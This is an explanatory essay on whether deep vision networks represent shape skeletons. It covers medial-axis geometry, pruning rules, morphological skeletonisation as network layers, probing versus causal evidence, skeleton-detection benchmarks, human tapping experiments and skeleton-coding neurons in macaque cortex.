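# Do deep vision networks learn internal shape skeletons?

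## What is a shape skeleton, and what would count as a network representing one?

A shape skeleton is a set of thin lines that run through a shape, halfway between its sides. The skeleton of a letter Y painted with a broad brush is roughly the same Y written with a fine pen. Researchers in computer graphics, image analysis and human vision use skeletons as compact descriptions of shape, because they show which parts an object has and how the parts join but leave out most of the detail of the outline.

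Deep vision networks are computer programs with millions of adjustable numbers, which engineers set by training the program on large collections of images, often to name the object in each picture. This kind of training doesn't supply skeletons, but a network may still learn to compute them as it processes a picture to produce a name. To test whether it does, researchers need to define exactly which lines count as a skeleton and what they would have to find inside a network to say that it represents one.

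### The medial axis and its transform

Tagliasacchi (2012), in *Skeletal Representations and Applications*, traces skeleton extraction to Harry Blum's 1967 work on the medial axis, which is the exact, geometric version of a skeleton. The medial axis has several definitions. The most useful one describes it as the set of points inside a shape that have two or more closest points on the boundary, unlike most interior points, which have only one.

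Blum originally defined the skeleton using discs. A disc inside the shape is maximal if no larger disc inside the shape contains it, and the skeleton is made up of the centres of all the maximal discs. This definition is linked to nearest points because a disc that touches the boundary at one point can normally move away from that point and grow, while a disc wedged between two sides cannot.

Another way to picture Blum's idea is to treat the shape as a field of dry grass whose whole boundary is lit at the same moment. The fire burns inward at constant speed, and the medial axis is the set of points where fronts from different parts of the boundary meet and go out.

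These definitions are almost equivalent. Attali, Boissonnat and Edelsbrunner (2009), in *Stability and Computation of Medial Axes*, report that every point of the medial axis is the centre of a maximal disc, and that any other centres of maximal discs are limits of medial-axis points. An ellipse has two such extra centres, one at each end of its medial axis, where the maximal disc touches the outline at only one point. No experiment on images could detect a difference of single points.

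The fire also gives a simple way to picture the distance map, an image that records, at each point inside a shape, the distance to the nearest boundary point. If the fire moves at unit speed, that distance is the time at which it arrives. Gierke and Peter (2025), in *Skeletonisation Scale-Spaces*, write the distance map as

$$D(x) = \min_{y \in \partial O} d(x, y),$$

where $\partial O$ is the boundary of the object $O$ and $d$ is ordinary distance. With $D$ drawn as height, the shape turns into a roof whose slopes rise from the walls, and the medial axis lies under the ridges.

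The medial axis transform is the medial axis together with the value of $D$ at each of its points. This is enough to rebuild the shape, which is the union of the discs centred on the axis points with the recorded radii. No disc reaches outside the shape, because its radius is the distance from its centre to the nearest boundary point. The discs also cover the whole shape, because every interior point is the centre of some disc inside the shape, that disc is either maximal or contained in a maximal one, and the union includes all the maximal discs. On a pixel grid the discs are only approximately round, and Gierke and Peter note that the rebuilt shape can then differ from the original.

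The medial axis without the radii doesn't determine a shape. A straight segment of length 4 with radius 1 throughout gives a bar with rounded ends. The same segment with radius ½ gives a bar half as thick with the same medial axis. The two bars differ in surface form, meaning the thickness, taper and bulge of an object's parts. An experimenter can therefore change surface form while holding the skeleton fixed.

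### A rectangle, with and without a bump

Take a rectangle 6 units long and 2 high, with its lower left corner at the origin. Its distance map is

$$D(x, y) = \min(x,\; 6 - x,\; y,\; 2 - y).$$

The centre, (3, 1), is 1 unit from both long sides, so it lies on the medial axis. The point (3, 0.5) is closest to the lower side alone, so it is not on the axis. Equivalently, the disc of radius 0.5 around it lies inside the disc of radius 1 around the centre. Points to the left and right of the centre remain equally close to both long sides, and a short side becomes equally close at (1, 1) and (5, 1). The central segment between these two points has length 4 and radius 1 throughout.

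Two branches run diagonally from each end of the segment to the nearest corners. Each point on a branch is equally far from the nearest long side and the nearest short side. Each branch has length √2, about 1.41, and the radius along it falls steadily from 1 to 0 at the corner. The complete skeleton has one segment and four branches, with a total length of about 9.66.

The parts of this skeleton contribute unequally to the shape's area. The discs centered on the central segment alone cover a bar with semicircular ends, whose area is 8 + π, or about 11.14 of the rectangle's 12. The four diagonals make up more than half of the skeleton's length but add only the remaining 0.86, in the corners.

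Adding a tiny triangular bump to the middle of the upper side creates a new skeleton branch about 1.1 units long, which runs from the bump's tip down to the central segment. The triangle is 0.2 wide at its base and 0.1 high, with its tip at (3, 2.1). Each point along this branch has two closest boundary points. Near the tip, these lie on the bump's two slanting sides, and further down they are the two corners where the bump joins the upper side. The branch ends at a height of 1.0025, where the lower side of the rectangle is as close as the corners.

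Even a bump too small to see adds a long branch. For a bump of height $h$ and half-width $w$, both small, the branch has length $1 + h - w^2/4$, which approaches 1, half the height of the rectangle, as the bump vanishes.

This is a general defect of the medial axis. Tagliasacchi explains that every convex corner of a polygon produces a branch, however small the feature it belongs to. Perhaps the clearest case is the disc, whose medial axis is a single point. Lieutier and Wintraecken (2023), in *Hausdorff and Gromov-Hausdorff stable subsets of the medial axis*, use it to illustrate that an arbitrarily small, smooth change to the boundary can change the axis drastically. The change typically takes the form that Attali and colleagues observe in flat shapes, where small modifications make branches appear or disappear while the rest of the axis stays in place. In the example, the central segment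 barely moves.

A pruned skeleton is one from which a procedure has removed the branches caused by small bumps. One sensible criterion for removing a branch is how much of the shape depends on it. Deleting the bump's branch reduces the rebuilt shape's area by less than 0.01 units out of 12.01. Gierke and Peter use losses of this kind to decide which skeleton points to discard first.

Other criteria use a point's closest boundary points. Lieutier and Wintraecken describe one that keeps a point only if the smallest disc enclosing its closest boundary points has a radius of at least some threshold λ. On the central segment that radius is 1, and on the bump's branch it never exceeds 0.1 until the junction. A threshold of 0.2 therefore deletes the whole branch, but it also trims 0.4 units from the outer end of every diagonal. Another rule keeps a point if the lines to two of its closest boundary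 points form a large enough angle. The angle is 180° on the central segment and 90° on the diagonals, so a threshold of 60° leaves both intact. However, the angle is also 90° near the tip of the bump, so the rule leaves a stub there, about 0.27 long and disconnected from the rest of the skeleton. Tagliasacchi warns that filtering by angle can change how the skeleton connects.

So an object has many pruned skeletons, one for each pruning rule and threshold, and anyone who claims that a network represents "the" skeleton has to specify which one. We probably shouldn't expect a network to represent the full medial axis, because it is unstable and can contain branches that, according to the review *The many facets of shape*, bear no resemblance to the parts that people perceive. Even if a network's activity doesn't match the full axis, it might still match a pruned version well.

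The medial axis of a flat shape consists of curves, but that of a three-dimensional solid generally contains sheets. Graphics researchers often replace these sheets with a network of curves called a curve skeleton. Tagliasacchi finds no universally accepted definition of the term. Experimenters using pictures of solid objects can therefore derive the skeleton from either the silhouette or the solid, and the two skeletons may differ.

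The word "skeleton" also has an unrelated meaning in animation and pose estimation, where it refers to a body's joints and the rigid links between them. A pose skeleton marks the elbow even when the arm is straight, but the medial axis of a straight arm does not. A tree or a teapot has a medial axis but no joints. Evidence that a network locates joints is therefore not evidence that it computes a medial axis.

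### Networks, and what "absent from the input" means

A vision network processes an image in a series of steps called layers. Each layer computes new numbers from the previous layer's numbers. A layer is made up of units, each of which produces one number, called its activation, for a given input. Typically, a unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and applies a simple fixed function to the sum. Training adjusts the weights.

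Most of the relevant research uses convolutional networks or vision transformers. In a convolutional network, each unit receives input from a small window of the previous layer, and the same weights apply at every position in the image. Units in early layers therefore respond to small regions of the image, and units in later layers respond to progressively larger ones. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer, which cuts the image into square patches and processes them as a sequence. In every layer, the representation of each patch can incorporate information from all the others. A common version divides an image of 224 by 224 pixels into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels and represents each patch with 768 numbers in each of 12 successive layers. An additional set of numbers, the CLS token, corresponds to no patch and combines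 information from the whole image for the final answer.

Suppose the input to such a network is the 6 by 2 rectangle, filled in black on a white ground. The pixel at the centre lies on the medial axis, and the pixel halfway between the centre and the lower side doesn't. Both pixels and their immediate neighbours are black, so only a comparison of distances to different parts of the boundary can distinguish them. In this sense the skeleton is absent from the input. An edge, by contrast, is visible as a change from black to white within a window a few pixels wide.

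The skeleton adds no information to the image. Gierke and Peter treat it as a function that assigns one skeleton to every black-and-white image, so the image already contains everything needed to compute it. (In a photograph, the object must first be separated from the background.) Any network layer that preserves the outline therefore contains information about the skeleton, and finding that information is unremarkable. It would be remarkable to find that the network had converted the outline into a skeleton.

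### Decodable, explicit, used

Claims that a network "represents" something come in different strengths, and much of the disagreement over such claims comes from running them together.

The weakest is that a property is decodable, meaning that a probe can predict it from the network's activations. A probe is a separate model that a researcher trains on those activations, leaving the network unchanged. This is easy to satisfy if the probe is powerful enough. Even the raw pixels of the rectangle make its skeleton decodable, because a large probe could learn to compute the skeleton from them, and its success would then reflect what the probe learned.

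A property is explicit if a researcher can read it out with a simple method, usually a linear probe, which only takes a weighted sum of activations. The activations for each part of the image must also give the answer for that part. For skeletons, a weighted sum of a patch's activations would have to indicate whether the axis passes through that patch, with a positive result in the middle of the rectangle and a negative one near the side.

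*From Edges to Depth* (Sanghavi, 2026) gives a good example with a different property, depth. Linear probes estimated how far the surface in each image patch was from the camera, using only that patch's activations in a vision transformer trained only to classify images. Depth resembles a skeleton in that the pixels of one patch seldom determine it. The average error was about 0.88 metres at the best layers, compared with about 1.1 metres for an untrained control, the same network with random weights. Training accounts for this modest improvement. A more flexible probe with 257 times as many parameters did no better, so a weighted sum of the activations already captured what the probes could find.

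The third claim is that the network uses the property, meaning that the property affects what the network does. No probe can establish this, however simple or accurate. Sanghavi removed from the activations the single direction that his depth probe read, and the probe's error rose by 49 to 165 percent, depending on the layer. This result is evidence about how the network stores depth, but it doesn't show whether the network relies on depth to name objects.

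Huang and Chang (2025) give an example of use in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*. They trained a vision transformer to count black squares and bars, then ran it on an image with one object and transplanted activations from a run on an image with two. The activations came from the patch of an object that both images contained, so the number of visible objects did not change. When they did this in the middle layers, the network's answer changed from 1 to 2, so the activations at that patch affected the count.

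However, linear probes recovered the count poorly from those same middle-layer patches. In the final layers, probes on object patches read out the count with more than 90 percent accuracy, but transplanting the patches no longer changed the answer. The strongest claim therefore does not guarantee the others. Activations can have an effect even when the property of interest is hard to read from them, and information that is easy to read may have no effect.

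Huang and Chang worked with one network and simple synthetic images, and they call their account of the mechanism preliminary. With three or four objects, the transplants often moved the network's answer towards the right number without reaching it, which suggests that the middle-layer patches carried some intermediate signal about quantity rather than the count itself. A test for skeletons would face the same ambiguity. Activations that correlate with a medial axis may also carry information about an object's thickness or the position of its edges, and changing them could alter the network's answer for either reason.

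## Can a vision network compute a skeleton?

An ordinary convolutional network has the operations needed to compute a skeleton exactly, at least for a clean black-and-white shape. A method from the 1970s finds the skeleton by repeatedly trimming the shape's outer edge, and each of its steps matches a layer that these networks already have.

### A skeleton from erosion and dilation

The method takes an image whose pixels are 1 inside the shape and 0 outside, and centres a small window, usually 3 by 3 pixels, on each pixel in turn. Erosion keeps a shape pixel only if its whole window lies inside the shape, which strips a layer one pixel thick from the boundary. Dilation sets a pixel to 1 if its window contains at least one shape pixel, which adds a layer one pixel thick. An opening is an erosion followed by a dilation. The dilation restores most of what the erosion removed, but not parts too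 narrow for the window to fit inside.

In 1977 Christian Lantuéjoul derived a formula that builds a skeleton from these operations: erode the shape repeatedly, and at each step keep the pixels that an opening would remove. If $X$ is the shape, $B$ the window, $X \ominus nB$ the shape after $n$ erosions and $\circ$ an opening, the skeleton is

$$S(X) = \bigcup_{n \ge 0} \Big[ (X \ominus nB) \setminus \big( (X \ominus nB) \circ B \big) \Big].$$

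The pixels kept at a given step are the residue of that step. They are the centres of maximal squares, which replace the maximal discs in Blum's definition. A pixel survives $n$ erosions if a square reaching $n$ pixels from it in every direction fits inside the shape. It belongs to the residue if no square of the next size up contains that square and also fits inside the shape.

In a filled bar 3 pixels high and 7 long, a 3 by 3 window fits at five positions, and together the five windows cover the whole bar. An opening therefore removes nothing, and the first residue is empty. One erosion leaves only the centres of those five windows, a row of 5 pixels along the middle of the bar. No 3 by 3 window fits inside a single row, so an opening now removes all of it, and the second residue is the entire row. A further erosion leaves nothing, so this row is the whole skeleton. Expanding each of its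 pixels into a 3 by 3 square rebuilds the bar.

This skeleton has no diagonal branches, unlike the 6 by 2 rectangle's, because squares fill corners that round discs can't. With a cross-shaped window of five pixels, the first residue contains the bar's four corner pixels and the second contains the central row. Together they make a small copy of the rectangle's skeleton, with one segment and four diagonals. The result therefore depends on the choice of window as well as the pruning rule.

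Lantuéjoul's formula guarantees an exact reconstruction of the shape but not a connected skeleton. For example, if a handle 3 pixels wide sticks out from the middle of one side of a 5 by 5 square, the skeleton consists of the square's central pixel and a line along the handle, separated by a one-pixel gap. Thinning algorithms that keep the skeleton in one piece need more complex rules.

### The same steps as network layers

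A single convolutional unit can perform an erosion. It adds up the nine pixels in its window, subtracts 8 and applies ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The result is 1 if all nine pixels are 1, and 0 otherwise. A dilation takes two layers. The first subtracts the sum of the window from 1 and applies ReLU, which gives 1 only if the window is empty, and the second subtracts that result from 1. To get the residue, the network subtracts the opening of the eroded image from the eroded image and applies ReLU. No pixel appears in two residues, so their sum is the skeleton. An engineer could therefore set a convolutional network's weights by hand so that it skeletonises black-and-white shapes.

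Shit, Paetzold and colleagues (2020), in *clDice*, extended the method to images with intermediate grey values. They wanted to train networks to mark out blood vessels, neurons and roads without breaking them, and for this they needed an error measure that compares skeletons. Training adjusts each weight according to how a small change in it would affect the error, so the skeleton in the error measure has to change gradually with the image. Their "soft skeleton" uses min-pooling, which outputs the smallest value in each window, as erosion, and max-pooling, which outputs the largest, as dilation. Starting from an image $I$ and an empty skeleton $S$, the algorithm repeats

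$$R = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(I - \mathrm{maxpool}(\mathrm{minpool}(I))\big), \qquad S \leftarrow S + (1 - S)\,R, \qquad I \leftarrow \mathrm{minpool}(I).$$

The factor $1 - S$ keeps the total from exceeding 1 when a grey pixel contributes at several steps. On a black-and-white image, the result matches Lantuéjoul's if the windows are the same.

In practice, erosion and dilation may use different windows. The code in MONAI, an open-source library for medical imaging, erodes with line-shaped windows and dilates with a full 3 by 3 window. For the 3 by 7 bar, this gives the same result as using 3 by 3 windows for both steps. But MONAI's combination reduces a five-pixel cross to its central pixel, while using 3 by 3 windows for both steps keeps all five pixels.

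The soft skeleton is part of the error measure, not the network, and Shit and colleagues write that they are not interested in having the network learn centrelines. So if a network trained this way produces better-connected vessels, that is not evidence of a skeleton inside it. The algorithm is relevant to this question because it consists entirely of operations that standard deep-learning software supplies.

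### Wide shapes need deep networks

Each erosion makes a bar 2 pixels narrower. A bar of odd width $w$ shrinks to a single row after $(w-1)/2$ erosions, and the opening that isolates this row takes one more erosion and a dilation. The method therefore needs $(w+3)/2$ pooling layers in sequence, which is 3 for the bar in the example and 52 for a bar 101 pixels wide. Shit and colleagues set the number of repetitions to at least the largest radius in the image, because fewer would leave the skeleton incomplete. In their experiments, this meant between 5 and 25 repetitions.

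Different weights could hardly reduce the number of layers needed with windows of the same size. After $L$ layers of 3 by 3 windows, the output at a pixel depends only on pixels up to $L$ steps away. In a long bar 101 pixels wide, a pixel on the central row is 51 steps from the nearest background pixel, and its neighbour in the next row is 50 steps away. In a network of 49 layers or fewer, both outputs depend only on shape pixels, so they must be identical, and the network cannot mark the axis without also marking the row beside it. The network therefore needs at least 50 layers, and the method uses 52.

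Practical networks get around the limit by lowering the resolution in stages. After five halvings, a 3 by 3 window spans 96 by 96 pixels of the original image. But each position then represents a block of 32 by 32 pixels, which is too coarse to locate a thin line. Many skeleton detectors therefore combine late, coarse layers with early, fine ones. A vision transformer is less limited because its patches exchange information in every layer, but it still has to locate the axis within a patch.

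### Networks trained on skeleton labels

Suitable weights exist, but training might not find them. *SkelNetOn 2019* (Demir, Hahn and colleagues, 2019) describes a public competition to test how well trained networks compute skeletons. Its dataset has 1,725 shapes in 90 categories, with 1,218 for training and the rest for validation and testing. The labels are pruned skeletons. For each shape, an algorithm produced three skeletons, whose reconstructions stayed within 2, 4 or 6 pixels of the original. The organisers picked the one that looked most coherent and deleted any remaining spurious branches. A network that reproduces these labels has therefore learned a particular idea of a good skeleton, based partly on the organisers' judgement.

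The competition had three tasks, and the organisers trained a baseline network for each, which entrants had to beat to qualify for a prize:

- **Pixels.** The network receives a black-and-white image of 256 by 256 pixels and marks the skeleton pixels. The baseline reached an F1 score of 0.624. F1 combines the share of marked pixels that are correct with the share of true skeleton pixels found, and its maximum is 1.
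- **Points.** The shape is a cloud of points, and the network picks out those on the skeleton. The overlap between predicted and true classes, averaged over skeleton and non-skeleton points, was 58.9 percent.
- **Curves.** The network outputs each branch as a smooth curve with a radius along it, which amounts to a medial axis transform. The error was 121 on training shapes but 1,405 on validation shapes, down from around 50,000 at the start of training.

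The curve baseline usually got the shape's location, orientation and size right, but it often missed long, thin parts such as the neck of a guitar. Its branches only occasionally joined up. The large gap between its two errors suggests that it had partly memorised the training shapes.

For the pixel baseline, Demir and colleagues gave the network the shape's distance map instead of the black-and-white shape, and found that this improved learning significantly. The distance map already contains the comparison between distant parts of the boundary, which is the hard part of the computation. To find the axis, the network then mostly has to find ridges in the map, which requires only a small window.

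Most later work starts from photographs, where a network has to find the object as well as its axis. Two detectors show how well current networks do this. Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer to predict the skeleton together with its endpoints and junctions (*Topology-Aware Skeleton Detection via Lighthouse-Guided Structured Inference*). Rao, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave a convolutional network both the photograph and a map of estimated distances from the camera (*Depth-Dominant Skeleton Detection for Natural Scenes*). The table compares the two detectors' F-measures, which combine precision and recall as F1 does, with those of HED, a 2015 edge-detection network that both teams use as a baseline.

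| Benchmark | Images | HED | Fu and colleagues | Rao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SK506 | 506 | 0.542 | 0.786 | 0.779 |
| SK-LARGE | 1,491 | 0.497 | 0.822 | 0.819 |
| WH-SYMMAX | 328, all of horses | 0.732 | 0.911 | 0.909 |
| SymPASCAL | 1,435, often with several objects | 0.369 | 0.592 | 0.644 |

The differences between the two on the first three benchmarks are too small to mean much. The two papers' scores for an older detector, BlumNet, differ by more than that, with one giving 0.826 on SK-LARGE and the other 0.813. These scores also aren't comparable with the SkelNetOn figure. Rao and colleagues count a predicted pixel as correct if it lies within 1 percent of the image's diagonal from a true one. The SkelNetOn pixel task allows no tolerance, so a straight skeleton drawn one pixel too far to the left would score zero.

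These benchmarks partly measure how well a network finds the object. When Rao and colleagues gave a single network only the photograph, it scored 0.517 on SymPASCAL. With only the depth map, which has clear object outlines and little texture, the same network scored 0.614. The depth map made the outline easier to see without making the axis easier to compute from it.

A network can also score well while producing broken skeletons. On 100 test images of horses, only 19 percent of the skeletons from Fu and colleagues' network were in one piece. A separate procedure that joins loose ends along paths where the network's confidence is relatively high raised this to 44 percent. In both systems, the network produces a map of how likely each pixel is to lie on the axis, and a conventional thinning algorithm then reduces the map to a line one pixel wide.

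### What these successes say about networks trained on other tasks

Like most skeleton detectors, both systems use a backbone, a type of network designed for general image tasks, to turn the image into features for the rest of the system. Their use of a backbone doesn't show that those features already contained skeletons which the detector merely extracted.

The training procedures don't support this conclusion. Rao and colleagues started both of their backbones from pretrained weights, then trained them on skeletons along with everything else except the separate network that estimates depth, whose weights they held fixed. Fu and colleagues also trained their whole system end to end, with a Swin-Base transformer as its backbone, and do not specify its starting weights. In both cases skeleton training changed the backbone, so whatever the finished backbone computes may have been absent before.

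Rao and colleagues' system makes the mistake particularly easy because the part that turns features into a skeleton map is so small. It has only 0.35 million adjustable weights, while the backbones and the modules that link them have about 19 million. But training also adjusted the backbones throughout 80 passes over the images, at a third of the learning rate of the other parts. The small readout's success would suggest that the pretrained backbones supplied most of the computation only if they had stayed frozen. Pretraining could have helped just by supplying good edge detectors and a way to tell objects from backgrounds. Testing whether the original network computes a skeleton requires frozen weights, a simple readout and an untrained network as a control.

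### Networks fitted to distance functions

Skeletons also appear in networks that don't process images. Graphics researchers often store a shape as a network that takes the coordinates of a point and outputs the distance from that point to the shape's surface. These networks are usually small and fully connected, and each is fitted to a single shape. The medial axis appears as a crease along the ridges of the distance map that the network computes.

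The vertical line through the centre of the 6 by 2 rectangle shows how. At height $y$ the distance to the boundary is $\min(y, 2-y)$, which rises with slope 1 up to $y = 1$ and then falls with slope −1. A network with one ReLU unit computes this exactly, as

$$\min(y,\, 2-y) = y - \mathrm{ReLU}(2y - 2).$$

The crease lies where the unit switches on, which is precisely the medial axis.

Larger networks rarely do this so neatly. Niu, Deng and colleagues (2026) explain in *SharpNet* that a network built from smooth functions can't contain a true crease, so it rounds the crease off. ReLU networks do have creases, but ordinary training doesn't confine them to the right places, and extra ones appear elsewhere. To fix this, they give the network an additional input that is creased along chosen curves and smooth everywhere else.

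Those curves can also move during training, so the network can in a sense learn a medial axis. Niu and colleagues tried this on a rectangle, whose axis has five pieces. They cut the true axis into 94 short segments, shifted the joints between them at random, and trained the network and the joint positions together to match the distance function. Over 300,000 training steps, the curves moved back towards the true axis. However, the starting curves were already nearly correct, with the right number of branches connected in the right way.

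Kong, Zong and colleagues (2024), in *Quasi-Medial Distance Field (Q-MDF)*, recover the medial axis of a solid object without such a starting point. They fit one function to the distance from the surface and another, the medial field, to the local thickness. The medial field at a point is the radius at the place where a straight line from the nearest surface point, drawn inwards through that point, meets the medial axis. Subtracting the distance from the medial field gives the remaining distance to the axis along that line, which is zero only on the axis.

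In the rectangle, the point (3, 0.5) is 0.5 from the boundary and its medial field is 1. The difference, 0.5, is its true distance from the axis. The difference is also 0.5 at the point (0.5, 1), but the nearest diagonal branch of the axis is only about 0.35 away, which is why the method's name contains "quasi". A separate algorithm then wraps a surface around the region where the difference is close to zero and collapses that surface into a thin mesh.

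These networks take coordinates rather than images as input, and each represents only one shape, so they provide little direct evidence about networks that name objects. They do show that a network can contain a medial axis that no unit encodes. The axis lies along creases in the fitted distance function, and finding them requires comparing outputs at neighbouring points. If an image network computed distances to object boundaries, it would contain skeletons in the same indirect way, and researchers would have to be careful not to mistake the distance map for the skeleton.

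### Supplying the medial axis as an extra input

Rezanejad, Downs and colleagues (2018), in *Scene Categorization from Contours*, found that directly giving networks information about the medial axis affected how they classified line drawings of scenes such as beaches, offices and city streets. This suggests that the networks had not already extracted everything useful about the medial axis themselves.

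They computed the medial axes of the regions between the lines of each drawing and used the radius $R$ along them to assign three weights to every point on the lines. The separation weight is higher where neighbouring lines are further apart. The ribbon weight is highest where the lines run parallel, like the two edges of a road. If $s$ is the distance travelled along a short stretch of the axis, it is

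$$S_{\text{ribbon}} = \frac{\int ds}{\int \sqrt{1 + R'(s)^2}\; ds}.$$

On the central segment of the rectangle, the radius is constant and the ribbon weight is 1. On the diagonals, where the radius changes steadily, the ribbon weight is about 0.82. The taper weight is 1 in both places because it falls only when the radius changes at an uneven rate. It is therefore also high for pairs of lines that converge in perspective.

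Rezanejad and colleagues took two standard networks, VGG16 and ResNet50, already trained on photographs, and used the drawings to train only a linear classifier on their final features. They put the plain lines and the weighted versions in the three input channels that normally carry red, green and blue. On 475 drawings by artists, in six categories, VGG16's accuracy rose from 86.5 percent with the lines alone to 95.0 percent with the ribbon and separation weights added. On computer-made drawings from MIT67, a set of 67 kinds of indoor scene, it rose from 26.4 to 29.8 percent. On Places365, with 365 categories, ResNet50's accuracy rose from 8.0 to 14.2 percent.

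The abstract concludes that the weights seem to add useful information "not available when CNNs are trained to use contours alone". (CNNs are convolutional networks.) Taken literally, this can't be right. The weights are functions of the contours, as the paper's own introduction notes, so they add no more information to the drawing than a skeleton adds to an image. An ideal classifier would do equally well with or without the weights. (A small exception is possible: if the drawings were shrunk before they entered the network, weights computed at full size could preserve some detail that the shrinking destroyed.)

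The gain therefore shows that these networks, with a linear classifier on top, failed to extract from the lines some of the information that the medial axis makes easy to get. Similarly, according to the introduction, state-of-the-art networks do not extract such measures automatically. This is some evidence against the idea that training on photographs produces ready-made skeletons, and it is more direct than any evidence from the supervised detectors.

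I wouldn't give it much weight, though. The networks had learned from photographs, and line drawings are unfamiliar to them. VGG16's accuracy on MIT67 was 72.5 percent with the original photographs. A network might compute something like an axis for a solid, textured object but not for thin lines on a white page. The classifier also used only the final features, so information in earlier layers could have been lost. None of the reported combinations includes a weighting unrelated to the medial axis, so it's unclear how much of the gain comes from symmetry and how much from putting varied signals into channels that normally carry colour.

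Rezanejad and colleagues leave open whether the architecture can't represent these weights or the training doesn't produce them. The hand-built network described earlier is evidence against the first explanation, at least for the axis itself, because convolution and ReLU can compute the axis if the network is deep enough for the shape. More probably, training on photographs didn't reward the computation enough for the networks to learn it.

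## Why might a network learn skeletons without being trained to?

Training a network to name objects would favour skeletons only if they helped it find the right name, which they plausibly would. A dog looks different when it sits, runs or turns its head, and another dog may have a longer snout or thicker legs, but the label is the same. A network that names dogs needs a description that changes little across these images but a lot between dogs and chairs.

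A skeleton comes close to this. When a leg bends, its branch bends too but stays attached at the same place. When a leg gets thicker, the radii grow and the branch hardly moves. The branches also form a hierarchy, and Firestone and Scholl (2014), in *Please Tap the Shape, Anywhere You Like*, suggest that a recognition system could use it to compare shapes coarsely or finely as the task requires. This argument only works for a pruned skeleton, because the full medial axis has a long branch for every tiny bump.

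The other reason to expect skeletons is that biological vision seems to use them. People and monkeys also have to recognise objects that bend and vary, and if their brains compute skeletons to do it, training might lead a network to the same solution.

### Where people tap a shape

In 1978 Joseph Psotka asked people to draw a single dot anywhere inside a shape on paper. The combined dots from many people resembled the shape's medial axis. Firestone and Scholl revived the method with a tablet in Times Square. They showed 1,480 passers-by one outline each and asked them to tap once anywhere inside it.

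On a triangle, people's taps landed an average of 0.39 cm from the medial axis. The researchers simulated 50,000 sets of random taps, and even the closest set averaged 0.69 cm. On a rectangle, the averages were 0.50 cm for people and 1.06 cm for the closest random set.

Beating random taps is a weak test, because the centre of a rectangle lies on its medial axis, so the average distance would have been zero if everyone had tapped the centre. People do favour the centre, as Firestone and Scholl found with a guitar-like shape whose skeleton branches far from its middle. A better test compares the medial axis with other lines through the centre. The taps on the rectangle were slightly closer to the medial axis than to the diagonals, even though the diagonals are 10 percent longer in total. The taps were 0.57 cm from the diagonals on average.

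When a trapezoid was shown alone, people's taps followed its medial axis. Then the experimenters put a red triangular sticker on the screen over its top edge, so that it looked like the lower part of a partly hidden triangle. The taps moved towards the medial axis of the whole triangle, although people were still told to tap only within the same white area. A habit of avoiding the visible edges wouldn't produce this shift. The result suggests that people's visual systems infer the complete object before finding its axis.

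People don't seem to know that their taps follow the medial axis. Firestone and Scholl described the rectangle experiment to 100 other people and showed them nine possible patterns of taps. Only 3 percent picked the medial axis, fewer than the 11 percent expected from guessing.

### Which skeleton the taps follow

Firestone and Scholl also cut a small notch into one edge of the triangle and the rectangle. The taps then fitted the notched shape's full medial axis, including the extra branches, better than the intact shape's axis. This is a problem for the recognition argument, which depends on a skeleton that ignores small damage.

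In *Skeletal representations of shape in human vision*, Ayzenberg, Chen and colleagues (2019) came to the opposite conclusion. They collected single taps from 2,062 people and argued that average distance is a misleading measure, because a longer skeleton passes close to more of the shape. An evenly spaced grid of points would score better than any skeleton on this measure.

Their alternative treats each tap as an attempt to hit a point on the skeleton, plus some error. If $T$ is the skeleton, $|T|$ its length and $\sigma^2$ the variance of the error, the probability density of a tap at $x$ is

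$$h(x \mid \sigma^2) = \frac{1}{|T|} \int_{T} g(x \mid \sigma^2, \theta)\, d\theta,$$

where $g$ is the density of taps aimed at the point $\theta$. Dividing by $|T|$ means that a longer skeleton spreads its predictions more thinly, so an extra branch improves the fit only if enough people tap near it. A second version of the model adds a separate tendency to aim at the centre.

With this method, the medial axis fitted the taps on a rectangle, a T, a square and an arc better than the principal axes, which are straight lines through a shape's centre of mass. It also fitted the taps better than a model in which people merely avoid the edge. The researchers then tested rectangles with a notch in the edge or a hole inside, and compared the full medial axis with two pruned versions. Lenient pruning removes only the branches created by the notch or hole, and strict pruning also removes the branches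 to the rectangle's corners. The table gives the Bayesian information criterion, a measure of fit that penalises extra parameters, with lower values indicating a better model.

| Damage to the rectangle | Full medial axis | Lenient pruning | Strict pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small notch | 3,158 | 3,130 | 3,200 |
| Large notch | 3,208 | 3,165 | 3,211 |
| Small hole | 3,171 | 3,128 | 3,273 |
| Large hole | 3,282 | 3,191 | 3,210 |

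The leniently pruned axis matched the taps best every time. With the small notch, the taps were closer on average to the full axis (36 pixels) than to the leniently pruned one (41 pixels), but that is because the full axis is longer, an advantage the new method corrects for.

This may not fully explain why the two studies disagree. Firestone and Scholl had checked whether the notched shapes' longer axes also fitted taps on the intact shapes better, and found that the axes did not. Ayzenberg and colleagues acknowledge that it could matter that they used solid white shapes where Firestone and Scholl used outlines.

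The result also doesn't establish how a visual system would decide which branches to prune. Ayzenberg and colleagues knew which branches came from the damage because they had made it, but a visual system has no undamaged copy for comparison. The large notch took up about a quarter of the rectangle's height, so a rule that ignores only tiny features wouldn't remove its branches. Ayzenberg and colleagues suggest that people may keep a branch when it corresponds to a part of the object, such as the stem of the T.

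Tapping is also very different from recognising objects. People may tap along a skeleton because computing it draws their attention there. But they might instead be avoiding nearby edges, which would produce almost the same pattern. Ayzenberg and colleagues consider this second explanation difficult to rule out, although they would expect avoiding edges to produce the full axis, not the pruned one.

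### Pieces of skeleton in monkey cortex

Recordings from neurons give more direct evidence. *Medial Axis Shape Coding in Macaque Inferotemporal Cortex* (Hung, Carlson and Connor, 2012) reports on 111 neurons in two monkeys. The neurons were in the inferotemporal cortex, a late stage of the brain's object-recognition pathway. Earlier recordings had found neurons there that respond to the surfaces and boundaries of objects, while theorists had long predicted neurons that respond to skeletons.

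Experimenters cannot show a monkey every possible shape, so the team used each neuron's responses to choose which shapes to show next. They made variants of the shapes that produced strong responses, then repeated the process. For each neuron, they developed two families of shapes independently in this way. A description of what the neuron responded to had to hold in both families, which guards against a description that fits one family only by chance.

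The neurons responded to particular arrangements of 1 to 12 pieces of medial axis. Shapes that shared such an arrangement could strongly activate the same neuron even if they looked quite different overall. Neurons in this region typically also respond to surface features, such as curvature, so they don't represent only the skeleton.

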